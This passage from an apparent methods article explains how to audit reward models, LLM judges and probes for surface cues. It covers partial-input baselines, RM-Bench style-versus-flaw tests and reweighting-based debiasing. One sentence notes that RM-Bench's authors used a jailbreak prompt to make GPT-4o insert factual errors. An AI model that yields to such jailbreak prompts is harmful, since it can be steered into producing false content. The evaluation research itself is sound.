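Formatting is associated with rejected responses in the Focus part and with chosen responses in the Factuality part. A tester who pooled the two could wrongly conclude that formatting doesn't matter, so it is safer to audit each part of a dataset separately. Some patterns arise only from the topics a dataset happens to cover. In the Ties part, for example, the names of the houses in *Harry Potter* are associated with chosen responses (odds ratio 3.60).

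In the Safety result, when a prompt asks for personal information and the response contains a refusal phrase, the response is always a chosen one, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing is presumably what a good response does here, so the refusal is part of what the label is about, and only its wording, such as the apology, is a surface cue. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words like "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the opinion that the label records. No statistic can separate patterns that accompany the flaw from patterns that constitute it, so a person has to go through the list and decide.

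A pattern with a large odds ratio may also matter little in practice if it is rare. In MNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01) occurs in only 1% of the contradictions. The two sentences sharing more than two words has an odds ratio of 3.49, but this occurs in 88.5% of the cases where the second sentence follows from the first. A classifier's overall accuracy takes frequency into account, which is one reason to use both methods.

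### Testing whether a model uses the pattern

For RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava analyze only the data and don't test any reward models. Their causal test covers only BERT and RoBERTa, two small and fairly old language models that they trained to classify text.

The test works by editing examples:

1. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same.
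2. The pattern's own code confirms that it is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label without being told it.
3. The researchers measure how much the edit changes the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the pattern.
4. They count the pattern as one the classifier uses if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

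A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right label.

Of ten patterns in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One pattern on which they differed pairs a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. It is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 5.39). Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 6.8 points on average but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so an audit of the data can only identify cues that a model might rely on, however strong those cues are.

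The paper's main evidence for this point is the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01, which failed the test for both models. This evidence is less convincing because the test had only 27 usable examples of the pattern. The average fall was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for a negation pattern that passed with 421 examples, so 27 examples are too few to show whether the models use the pattern.

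Another limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that a rewrite can't hold everything else in the text constant and often removes several patterns at once. The measured effect is therefore an upper bound on what any single pattern contributes.

### When the visible answer predicts as well as the hidden states

The same audit applies to claims based on a model's internal states. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, trained a probe, which is a classifier that uses those states to identify correct answers. Such a probe may succeed only because the states reflect a surface cue that anyone could see in the answer.

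In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this with small models that wrote conclusions from logical premises. They compared probes with a baseline that used ten features of the visible answer, covering its length, format and completeness. The figures below are AUROCs from tests of transfer beyond the training data.

| Source of the correctness labels | Ten visible features | Probes on hidden states |
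|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| LLM judges, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| LLM judges, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Giving a predictor both the visible features and the hidden states did not improve its predictions, because these models usually failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which tended to make incorrect answers recognizable from the text.

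The keyword labels caused a separate problem. This heuristic counts an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference answer, and it labeled 15.7% of the answers correct. Only 5.5% were correct under the strict standard of the two LLM judges, so at least 65% of the answers the heuristic labeled correct failed that standard. Longer answers have more chances to include the right keywords, so a probe that picks up length from the hidden states can predict the label without any information about correctness. It will keep doing so on new problems if length helps there too. Villuri and colleagues found that this artificial signal survived their transfer tests, although people often take passing such tests as proof that a probe has found something real.

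They conclude only that this design can't show that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the text does, not that the states lack such information. The equivalent precaution for a discriminator is to check how the labels were produced before interpreting any agreement with them. If labelers criticized long summaries more often simply because there was more to criticize, a word counter and a discriminator would both score higher for predicting that pattern.

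A predictor that combines surface features with hidden states also needs a check that the surface features still affect its predictions. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden values and a few surface features together, which left the surface features with 0.011% of the weight. The predictor was in effect using the hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden values and adding the surface features afterwards fixed this.

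### Question difficulty

Before the models had written anything, four features of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe that Villuri and colleagues tried. Difficulty is an awkward cue because it isn't in the answer. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested how well difficulty alone predicts which answers are flawed. He scored 192,315 public answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, rating each answer by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score, which uses neither the answer nor the question, reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers report for probes on internal states.

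The reason lies in how AUROC works. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and these two answers may or may not belong to the same question. Bulut separates the cases:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within questions) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between questions)

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A predictor that knows only the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. But λ is tiny in a large mixed dataset. If it is 0.01, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.5 within questions and 0.85 between them has a pooled AUROC of about 0.85, while one with 0.9 within questions and 0.6 between them has a pooled AUROC of only 0.60. If the dataset has one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC carries no information about within-question AUROC.

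Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of an answer, using 128 math problems with 256 answers each. Across problems, its AUROC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough failures to analyze, it was 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.527. So the probe mostly separated hard problems from easy ones. He later trained a probe to detect differences within problems and found a small signal, concentrated in three problems. In two of them, the successful answers were four to six times as long as the failed ones.

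The remedy is to compare answers to the same question, as best-of-2 does. Kirin's experiment with Ouro-RLTT shows that a probe can still help tell correct answers from incorrect ones when the question is fixed. The model solved synthetic logic problems, and the probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens, in answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On 1,164 questions, the hidden states added 0.153 to the AUROC of a baseline made of token probabilities. When the baseline included six facts about the question, they added only 0.053, and the confidence interval just included zero. But when comparing two answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs from questions it hadn't trained on, which is clearly better than chance (confidence interval 64% to 83%).

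Difficulty can't explain that result because the question was held fixed, but a visible cue largely can. A classifier that only counted words in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the correct answer usually took longer to state its conclusion. The probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first and 52% of the time otherwise. This cue may arise because the model reaches a conclusion too early when it answers incorrectly. A similar test on grade-school math gave 53%, too close to chance to show a signal.

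### When the classifier finds little

If a surface classifier does no better than chance, we can be reassured only about the features it used. Ravuru and Srivastava tried 95 patterns on the part of RewardBench 2 that covers precise instruction-following, and none held up. They say this could mean either that this part has no surface cues or that their method can't express them. An evasive tone, for example, is hard to detect with a line of code that could easily count bullet points.

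The choice of classifier makes a large difference too. On his first set of logic problems, Kirin gave three text classifiers the same 48 tokens. The one that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.641. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model designed for classifying text, reached 0.770, about the same as the probe on hidden states, while a fine-tuned Qwen model reached 0.552. A tester who had tried only the Qwen model might have concluded that the visible text barely predicted which answers were flawed. But DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last.

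Using ever stronger classifiers isn't a complete solution, because a strong enough one can detect more than surface cues. A language model that reads both the question and the answer might find the actual mistake, so its success wouldn't show that surface cues predict which answers are flawed. The tester can start with length alone, then add style and word counts, and use a fine-tuned language model last. That model should be given only the answer, so that it can't check the answer against the question.

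## Withholding the question or the source text

A classifier trained on answers alone can show which cues the data contain. The partial-input test reveals more about the discriminator itself by making it judge the answers alone too. If a summary is wrong only because it disagrees with an article, a discriminator that can't see the article has nothing to check the summary against. Its accuracy on pairs should fall to 50%, and any accuracy above that must come from something other than comparing the summary with the article.

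In the bridge example, neither 1913 nor 1931 looks like a mistake without the article. A discriminator that scores full sentences above clipped ones would still do so, and would keep any accuracy it gained that way.

### Running the test

1. Choose pairs in which the flaw can't be seen in the answer alone. A wrong opening date qualifies if the bridge is invented or obscure, but a model may simply remember when a famous bridge opened. A sum that doesn't add up doesn't qualify.
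2. Run the discriminator on each pair with the complete input, then again without the article or question. In a further run, substitute an article or question of the same kind from another item.
3. Compare the results pair by pair.
4. Check that the shortened prompt still makes sense to the model.

For step 3, the tester counts the pairs that the discriminator gets right only with the article and those it gets right only without it. The difference between the counts, divided by the total number of pairs, is the change in accuracy. McNemar's test uses the same two counts to assess whether the change could be due to chance. A claim that accuracy fell to the level of guessing also needs a large enough sample. With 400 pairs, guessing gives between about 45% and 55% nineteen times in twenty, so a discriminator that scores 55% by relying on style would be hard to tell from one that guesses.

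Step 4 matters because an instruction to check a summary against "the article below" makes no sense when no article follows. An LLM judge may refuse to answer, approve everything or object to everything, and a reward model may not have been trained on answers without questions. It helps to tell a judge that the article is unavailable and ask which summary is more likely to be accurate. The tester should also include some control pairs with a flaw that is visible in the answer alone, such as a summary that contradicts itself. If accuracy falls on those too, the new prompt is probably impairing the discriminator.

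### Hypothesis-only baselines

The test comes from natural language inference, the task in MNLI, where a model decides how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). Two groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% of the labels right on the SNLI dataset, where always giving the most common label would get 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets they got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI and clearly beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

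Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses on request, and many produced a contradiction by adding a negation. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

Like any audit of the data, these results don't show whether a model that sees both sentences ignores the premise. Gururangan and colleagues partly addressed this by dividing SNLI into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

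Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, thought this conclusion was premature. They took examples that a simple or partial-input model had labeled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed but the target sentence didn't. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, and the edit to the premise moves her from a lush green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old label and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the original data with all its cues, got over 70% of the new labels right for nearly every kind of change. The exception was changing a neutral pair into one where the hypothesis follows from the premise, for which it got only 42% right. So the model used the premise in most cases, even though the data would have let it do fairly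 well without the premise.

The same distinction applies to current LLM judges. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a benchmark in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's work and has to find the step with a planted error. A simple word-based classifier that reads each step separately, and so can't compare steps, found the error in all 311 logs from one text-game agent. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. In all but one of these logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, which revealed where the error was. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, while four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99. A cue in the data is therefore a more serious worry for a discriminator trained on such data, as reward models usually are, than for a general model that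 has only been prompted.

Even when a discriminator and a partial-input classifier are equally accurate, they may work differently. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the current turn each located 82 of 163 failures, but they had only 36 in common. GPT-4.1 found 46 (57%) of the 81 failures that the classifier missed. Xu and Gao call this percentage the residual accuracy. It is worth reporting whenever a discriminator is no more accurate overall than a partial-input classifier.

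### Reward models without the problem statement

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the partial-input test on reward models for math. They tested two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two models based on Llama 3.1 8B, one that scores steps and one that scores whole solutions. The problems came from the GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math benchmarks.

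They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured how much the smaller Skywork model's score for a solution changed, in either direction, when they altered its input. Removing the problem statement generally changed the scores least. Cutting the second half of the solution often changed them more, and cutting everything except the final answer changed them most. They then kept the solutions intact and altered the problem statements. Pairing a solution with the statement of a different problem had a moderate effect, while replacing the numbers in the statement with random ones had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K.

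Changes in score don't necessarily change which solution comes out on top, so Xu and colleagues also used the reward models to select solutions. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem and the reward model chose one. These are the percentages of correct answers with eight solutions per problem, averaged over four of the benchmarks:

| Reward model | No selection | Problem statement present | Statement removed | Statement of another problem |
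|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B, scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scoring steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The paper concludes that reward models "primarily assess coherence rather than true reasoning quality" and that people overstate the role of understanding the problem.

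The models evidently use the problem statement when they have it. If they ignored it, the wrong statement would do no more harm than a missing one, but the last column shows that it wiped out the whole benefit of selection for three of the four models. It's also reasonable for random numbers to change a solution's score, since a solution that was correct for the old numbers is usually wrong for the new ones. But a model could get the same result with less work by checking whether the numbers in the solution also appear in the problem, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from checking whether the solution is correct.

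Removing the problem statement may also have little effect because some mistakes are visible without it. Suppose a ferry carries 48 passengers in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, and the problem asks for the total. One wrong solution computes 48 ÷ 2 = 26 and answers 74. Another doubles instead of halving, computes 48 × 2 = 96 and answers 144. The first solution's mistake can be seen without reading the problem, and a discriminator that marks it down has found a real flaw. The second solution's arithmetic is correct, so its mistake can be seen only by comparing it with the problem. A partial-input test should include only errors of the second kind, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many of their wrong solutions were of each kind.

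The mix makes a large difference. Take an ideal case in which a reward model chooses correctly in 90% of pairs when it has the problem statement, and the flaw is visible within the solution in a share v of them. Without the statement, it still gets 90% of those pairs right and has to guess on the rest:

accuracy = 0.9v + 0.5(1 − v) = 0.5 + 0.4v

Its advantage over chance was 0.4 and is now 0.4v, so it keeps the share v. In the table, the two Llama-based models keep 71% and 77% of their gain from selection. A competent checker would give about the same result if roughly three quarters of the wrong solutions contained a visible mistake. This is only a rough comparison, since choosing among eight solutions isn't the same as choosing between two. The Skywork models gain only about two points from selection even before anything is withheld, which is too little to support much of a conclusion.

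A solution can also reveal the problem it answers. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the options from multiple-choice questions without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models did better than always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. They could sometimes infer the original question from the options, though this didn't fully explain their accuracy. A worked solution usually reveals more than a list of options, because it tends to include the problem's quantities and what they stand for. A reward model could reconstruct the problem from the solution and then check the solution against the reconstruction.

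A cleaner test would pair two solutions that are each correct for a slightly different problem. In one problem the afternoon ferry carries half as many passengers, and in the other it carries twice as many. Neither solution contains an internal mistake, and reconstructing the problem doesn't help, because each solution fits its own reconstruction. If a reward model still scores the solution to the actual problem higher without the problem statement, it must be using a cue.

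### Judges without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses flaws that suit the test better. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they don't give enough information to say. The reply reads as careful and honest, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once it also had the passages, the judge objected that one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

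The judges in the main comparison are Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have checked against documents, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it doesn't flag, so 0.5 is chance. These judges therefore get most of their advantage over chance from the document. The rest could come from facts they already know or from cues in the claims, and the study doesn't separate the two.

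Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the ability to judge internal coherence, which Xu and colleagues attribute to reward models, would be enough. They gave the judge that couldn't see the source a detector for contradictions within an answer. On RAGTruth, a set of answers with human-marked errors, the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, and false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. Most of these errors contradict the source while the answer remains consistent with itself, as step 1 of the test requires.

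The scoring method can hide the effect of withholding the source. Gemini found 366 of 562 marked errors (65%) without the source and 514 (91%) with it when a small language model decided whether each complaint identified the error. Under a rule that credited any complaint quoting the right words, Gemini found 95% without the source and 92% with it, so a tester who counted only the errors found could conclude that the source made no difference. The rule gives this result because a judge without the source complains so much that it quotes nearly everything. In a related comparison, the three judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers with no errors.

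#### When less input gives better judgments

HaluEval's question-answering set pairs a correct answer to each question with a made-up one. Gemini judged these answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when given the question but not the supporting text. Kumar and colleagues predicted that removing the question as well would lower accuracy, but it rose to 0.790, not far below the 0.852 it achieved with the supporting text. They suggest that the question led Gemini to think of its own answer and then reject any other, but they can't be sure because the prompts also differed in wording.

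This may explain why accuracy was so low with the question, but not how a judge reaches 0.790 from an answer alone. A judge can hardly check whether an answer is right without knowing the question. More likely, the made-up answers in this dataset look different from the correct ones. Anyone who measures a gap on these pairs should first run the surface classifiers from the previous section on them.

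Giving a judge the wrong source has a different effect from giving it none. When Kumar and colleagues substituted the source of another item on RAGTruth, false alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no source to 20.9, and the share of errors found rose from 61% to 76%, because the judge had become more likely to flag anything. With the correct source, it found 92% of the errors with only 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. Comparing answers in pairs cancels out any tendency to flag errors that applies equally to both.

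#### A reference answer beside the source

The most surprising result concerns reference answers, which many evaluation systems give their judges. FRANK is a collection of news summaries with a label for each sentence, and it includes a human-written summary of each article. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini on 632 sentences with different material:

| What the judge had besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
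|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge a good reference summary along with the article removed most of the benefit of giving it the article. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. If the reference for the bridge article leaves out the cost, a judge that compares the two summaries will flag any mention of the cost, even though the article gives it. Comparing two short texts is also easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, and the judge seems to have done the easier task. They present this explanation as an interpretation. The finding covers one judge and one dataset, although two further runs gave almost the same figures. The scores also depend on a language model to match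 each complaint to a sentence, and no person checked the matches.

The reference answer helped the judge on HaluEval's questions, which have a single correct answer. The judge reached an accuracy of 0.919 with the reference alone, and adding the reference to the supporting text raised its accuracy by about 0.05. Part of this benefit is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

A tester who withholds a source should therefore withhold any reference answer too, or the judge can compare the answer with the reference instead. The tester should also leave the reference out of the full-input condition. If the reference leads the judge to neglect the source, removing the source will have little effect, and the tester will underestimate how well the judge can use it.

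### Why a drop in accuracy is not enough

If accuracy falls to chance without the article, and the control pairs show that the prompt didn't cause the drop, then the model's verdicts on the full input depend on the article. They may still not depend on the flaw, because some cues appear only when both texts are present.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an extreme case by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The two words together reveal the label, but neither does alone. A classifier that sees only one sentence can therefore only guess from the code, while one that sees both can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

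They found a milder version in real data. On SNLI, a BERT classifier got 70.1% right from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun solves 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. In one of these, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying. A camera doesn't contradict crying, but children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

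One discriminator in the bridge example only measures how much of the article each summary covers, for instance by counting shared words. It would also lose its accuracy without the article.

| Result of withholding the text | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to chance, but not on control pairs with visible flaws | The verdicts depend on how the answer relates to the missing text | Whether they depend on the flaw or on a cue such as shared words |
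| Accuracy falls on the control pairs too | The shortened prompt disrupts the discriminator | Everything about the original verdicts |
| Accuracy stays above chance on flaws meant to be invisible | Something other than the missing text predicts the label | Whether this is a surface cue, a remembered fact or a reconstructed question |
| Accuracy barely changes on a mixture of flaws | The discriminator can do the job without the missing text | Whether it finds real mistakes inside the answers or uses cues |
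| Accuracy barely changes and was low to begin with | The discriminator gets little from the text | Whether a shorter text or no reference answer would help |
| Accuracy rises | The text or the original prompt was misleading the discriminator | Which of the two was responsible |
| Removing the text does little, but substituting another text does a lot | The discriminator uses the text when it is present | Whether it checks the answer or only matches topics and numbers |
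| A new classifier trained on answers alone does well | The dataset contains usable cues | Whether the discriminator uses them |

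## Changing the style and the flaw separately

Withholding the article can show that a discriminator compares the summary with it, but the discriminator might only be counting shared words. To find out whether the verdict depends on the wrong date, the tester has to change only the date. A second test keeps the wrong date and rewrites the summary in another style. If the discriminator tracks the flaw, its verdict should change with the date but not with the style.

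Together, the two edits produce four versions of the bridge summary. Suppose a discriminator rates them like this, on an invented scale from 0 to 10:

| | Clipped sentences | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 (sound) | 5 | 7 |
| Opened in 1913 (flawed) | 4 | 6 |

Correcting the date adds one point in either style, and writing in full sentences adds two points whether or not the date is right. The discriminator therefore scores a flawed summary in full sentences above a sound but clipped one, by 6 to 5. The error lowers the score by less than the full sentences raise it, so a tester who saw only this pair would wrongly conclude that the discriminator can't detect the error. If the styles are swapped, the sound summary wins by 7 to 4, and a tester who saw only that result would overestimate how well the discriminator detects the error.

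### Three styles for each answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models this way. In one example, which resembles the invented table, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

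The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, math and safety, each with a sound and a flawed answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, which removes the most obvious signs of authorship, but the harmful answers in the safety part come from another model. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its correct answers, and people checked the results. For math and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong solution.

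These original answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarized that to make a concise one. Three versions of the sound answer and three of the flawed one give nine pairs per prompt:

| | Flawed, concise | Flawed, detailed | Flawed, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
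| **Sound, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Sound, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of the three cells with that label. The easy cells contain cue-aligned pairs, in which the surface cue favours the sound answer, and the hard cells contain cue-opposed pairs, in which it favours the flawed one. The same terms apply to other cues, such as tone.

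A discriminator that responds only to the flaw has the same accuracy in all nine cells. One that responds only to length and formatting gets 100% on easy pairs, 0% on hard pairs and about 50% on normal ones. Real models fall in between, and two simple figures help to place them:

balanced accuracy = (easy + hard) / 2

cue effect = (easy − hard) / 2

(This is not the balanced accuracy reported for judges in the previous section.)

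### Scores from 2024 and 2026

In 2024, the reward model with the best overall score was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. It chose the sound answer in 89.0% of cue-aligned pairs but only 46.6% of cue-opposed pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. On cue-opposed math problems, it scored 28.4%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report more recent scores in *Patterning in Practice*, from reward models they trained on a public set of preference pairs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

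| Reward model | Scores from | Easy | Normal | Hard | Balanced accuracy | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 67.8 | 21.2 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 68.6 | 12.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 63.5 | −6.0 |
| Based on Gemma 2 9B | 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 65.0 | 22.6 |
| Based on Gemma 2 27B | 2026 | 87.7 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 66.0 | 21.7 |
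| Based on Llama 3.1 8B | 2026 | 86.2 | 71.5 | 46.6 | 66.4 | 19.8 |

The new models show almost the same pattern as the old ones, and tripling Gemma's size barely changed it. But the new models aren't the best available. Wang and colleagues say another group's models, trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, are state of the art in robustness to length and formatting.

Hard accuracy is not enough by itself. SOLAR's hard accuracy of 69.4% is the highest among the 20 best models of 2024, but it does worse on the "easy" pairs. It seems to favor short, plain answers, so the "easy" and "hard" labels are reversed for SOLAR. A tester should find out which style the discriminator favors before deciding which pairs are cue-opposed.

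RM-Bench also varies content and length along with style. A concise answer leaves out detail, so a reward model trained on human preferences may reasonably score a detailed answer higher even if it contains an error. Comparing the plain and Markdown versions of a detailed answer isolates style better, because their content should be the same. Answers in the same style can still differ in length. In the chat part, detailed answers average 351 tokens without a flaw and 406 with one. A model that scores longer answers higher is therefore at a disadvantage even on some of the normal pairs, where style is supposed to be equal.

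### What debiasing changed

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the preference for style by changing how much each training pair counts. They did this in four steps:

1. They trained a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs in the ordinary way.
2. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the model that still fit the training data. For each training pair, they checked whether the copies that fit this pair better also did better or worse on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. The result is the pair's susceptibility, an estimate of how the model's loss on each group would change if the pair counted for more.
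3. They chose a target, which was to raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on normal and hard ones, and solved for the smallest change in weights that should achieve it.
4. They trained a new model with those weights. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

For the model based on Gemma 2 9B, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and normal accuracy fell by 1.5. Balanced accuracy went from 65.0% to 65.1%. The cue effect shrank from 22.6 to 8.5 points, but on average the model became no better at telling sound answers from flawed ones. The averages conceal large differences between subjects:

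| Part of RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

On chat, easy and hard accuracy ended up almost equal, but both are well below the 74.3% for answers in the same style. A difference in style therefore still makes verdicts less accurate, though it no longer pushes them in one direction.

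The method changed almost nothing on code. The original model already performed close to chance when both answers had the same style, so even removing its style preference completely would probably have left it near chance.

The large loss on harmless requests occurs because the method penalizes length. On these requests, the flawed response is a refusal and the sound one is a real answer, which is usually longer. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a short refusal and the preferred one is at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Setting their weights back to 1 reduced the loss in easy accuracy from 44.1 to 13.3 points.

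The same method scored 82.0% on easy pairs, 71.2% on normal pairs and 52.6% on hard pairs when each of the five parts had its own target. Balanced accuracy rose modestly to 67.3%, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the simpler target. Neither benchmark is a fully independent test, because the targets came from RM-Bench and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

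*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found a similar trade-off in existing techniques, which consistently lost accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs as they gained accuracy on its hard pairs. A developer who reports only the gain on hard pairs may have removed the model's style preference without making it any better at detecting flaws.

### Models that ignore rewording and still miss errors

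Some discriminators pass the style test easily. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, edited math solutions in eight ways and measured how the scores of two process reward models changed. Four edits keep the meaning. The other four change the question, remove it, or add an unjustified assumption to the solution. Scores run from 0 to 1, and these are the average changes:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
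|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| New numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models almost entirely ignored the rewording. The Qwen model penalized most added assumptions but missed a substantial number, while the Skywork model missed most of them. Qwen hardly reacted when the question was missing, which is not necessarily a fault, since the solution hadn't changed. The paper contradicts itself about questions taken from another problem. Its text describes Skywork as reliably penalizing the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it, but its table of averages shows a bigger drop for Qwen.

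A model whose scores don't change with style may still know nothing about the flaw. A program that gave every solution a score of 0.9 would pass all four rewording tests. So would a program that only matched the numbers in the solution with those in the question, and it would also catch the edit that both reward models caught best. The paraphrase test that Ma and colleagues ran on *Personalized RewardBench* has the same limitation.

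Tiwari and colleagues suggest that process reward models may mainly detect fluent, reasoning-like text. The rewording tests can't show whether this is true, because the reworded solutions were presumably all fluent. Testing it would require correct solutions written in clumsy prose.

A model's score can also depend on style even when changing the style moves the score only slightly. If the score is a probability, lowering it by one unit in log-odds takes 0.50 to 0.27 but 0.99 only to 0.97. When most solutions score near 0 or 1, the average change will look small whatever the model responds to. Best-of-2 depends only on which answer scores higher, so a difference of 0.01 can decide it. A tester should also report how often rewording one answer reverses the choice.

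#### Too lenient, or unable to tell?

A discriminator may miss an error because it can't distinguish the flawed step from a sound one, or because it approves nearly everything. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found the second tendency in several models. On a benchmark of individual reasoning steps, Qwen's process reward model accepted 95% of the sound steps but rejected only 31% of the flawed ones.

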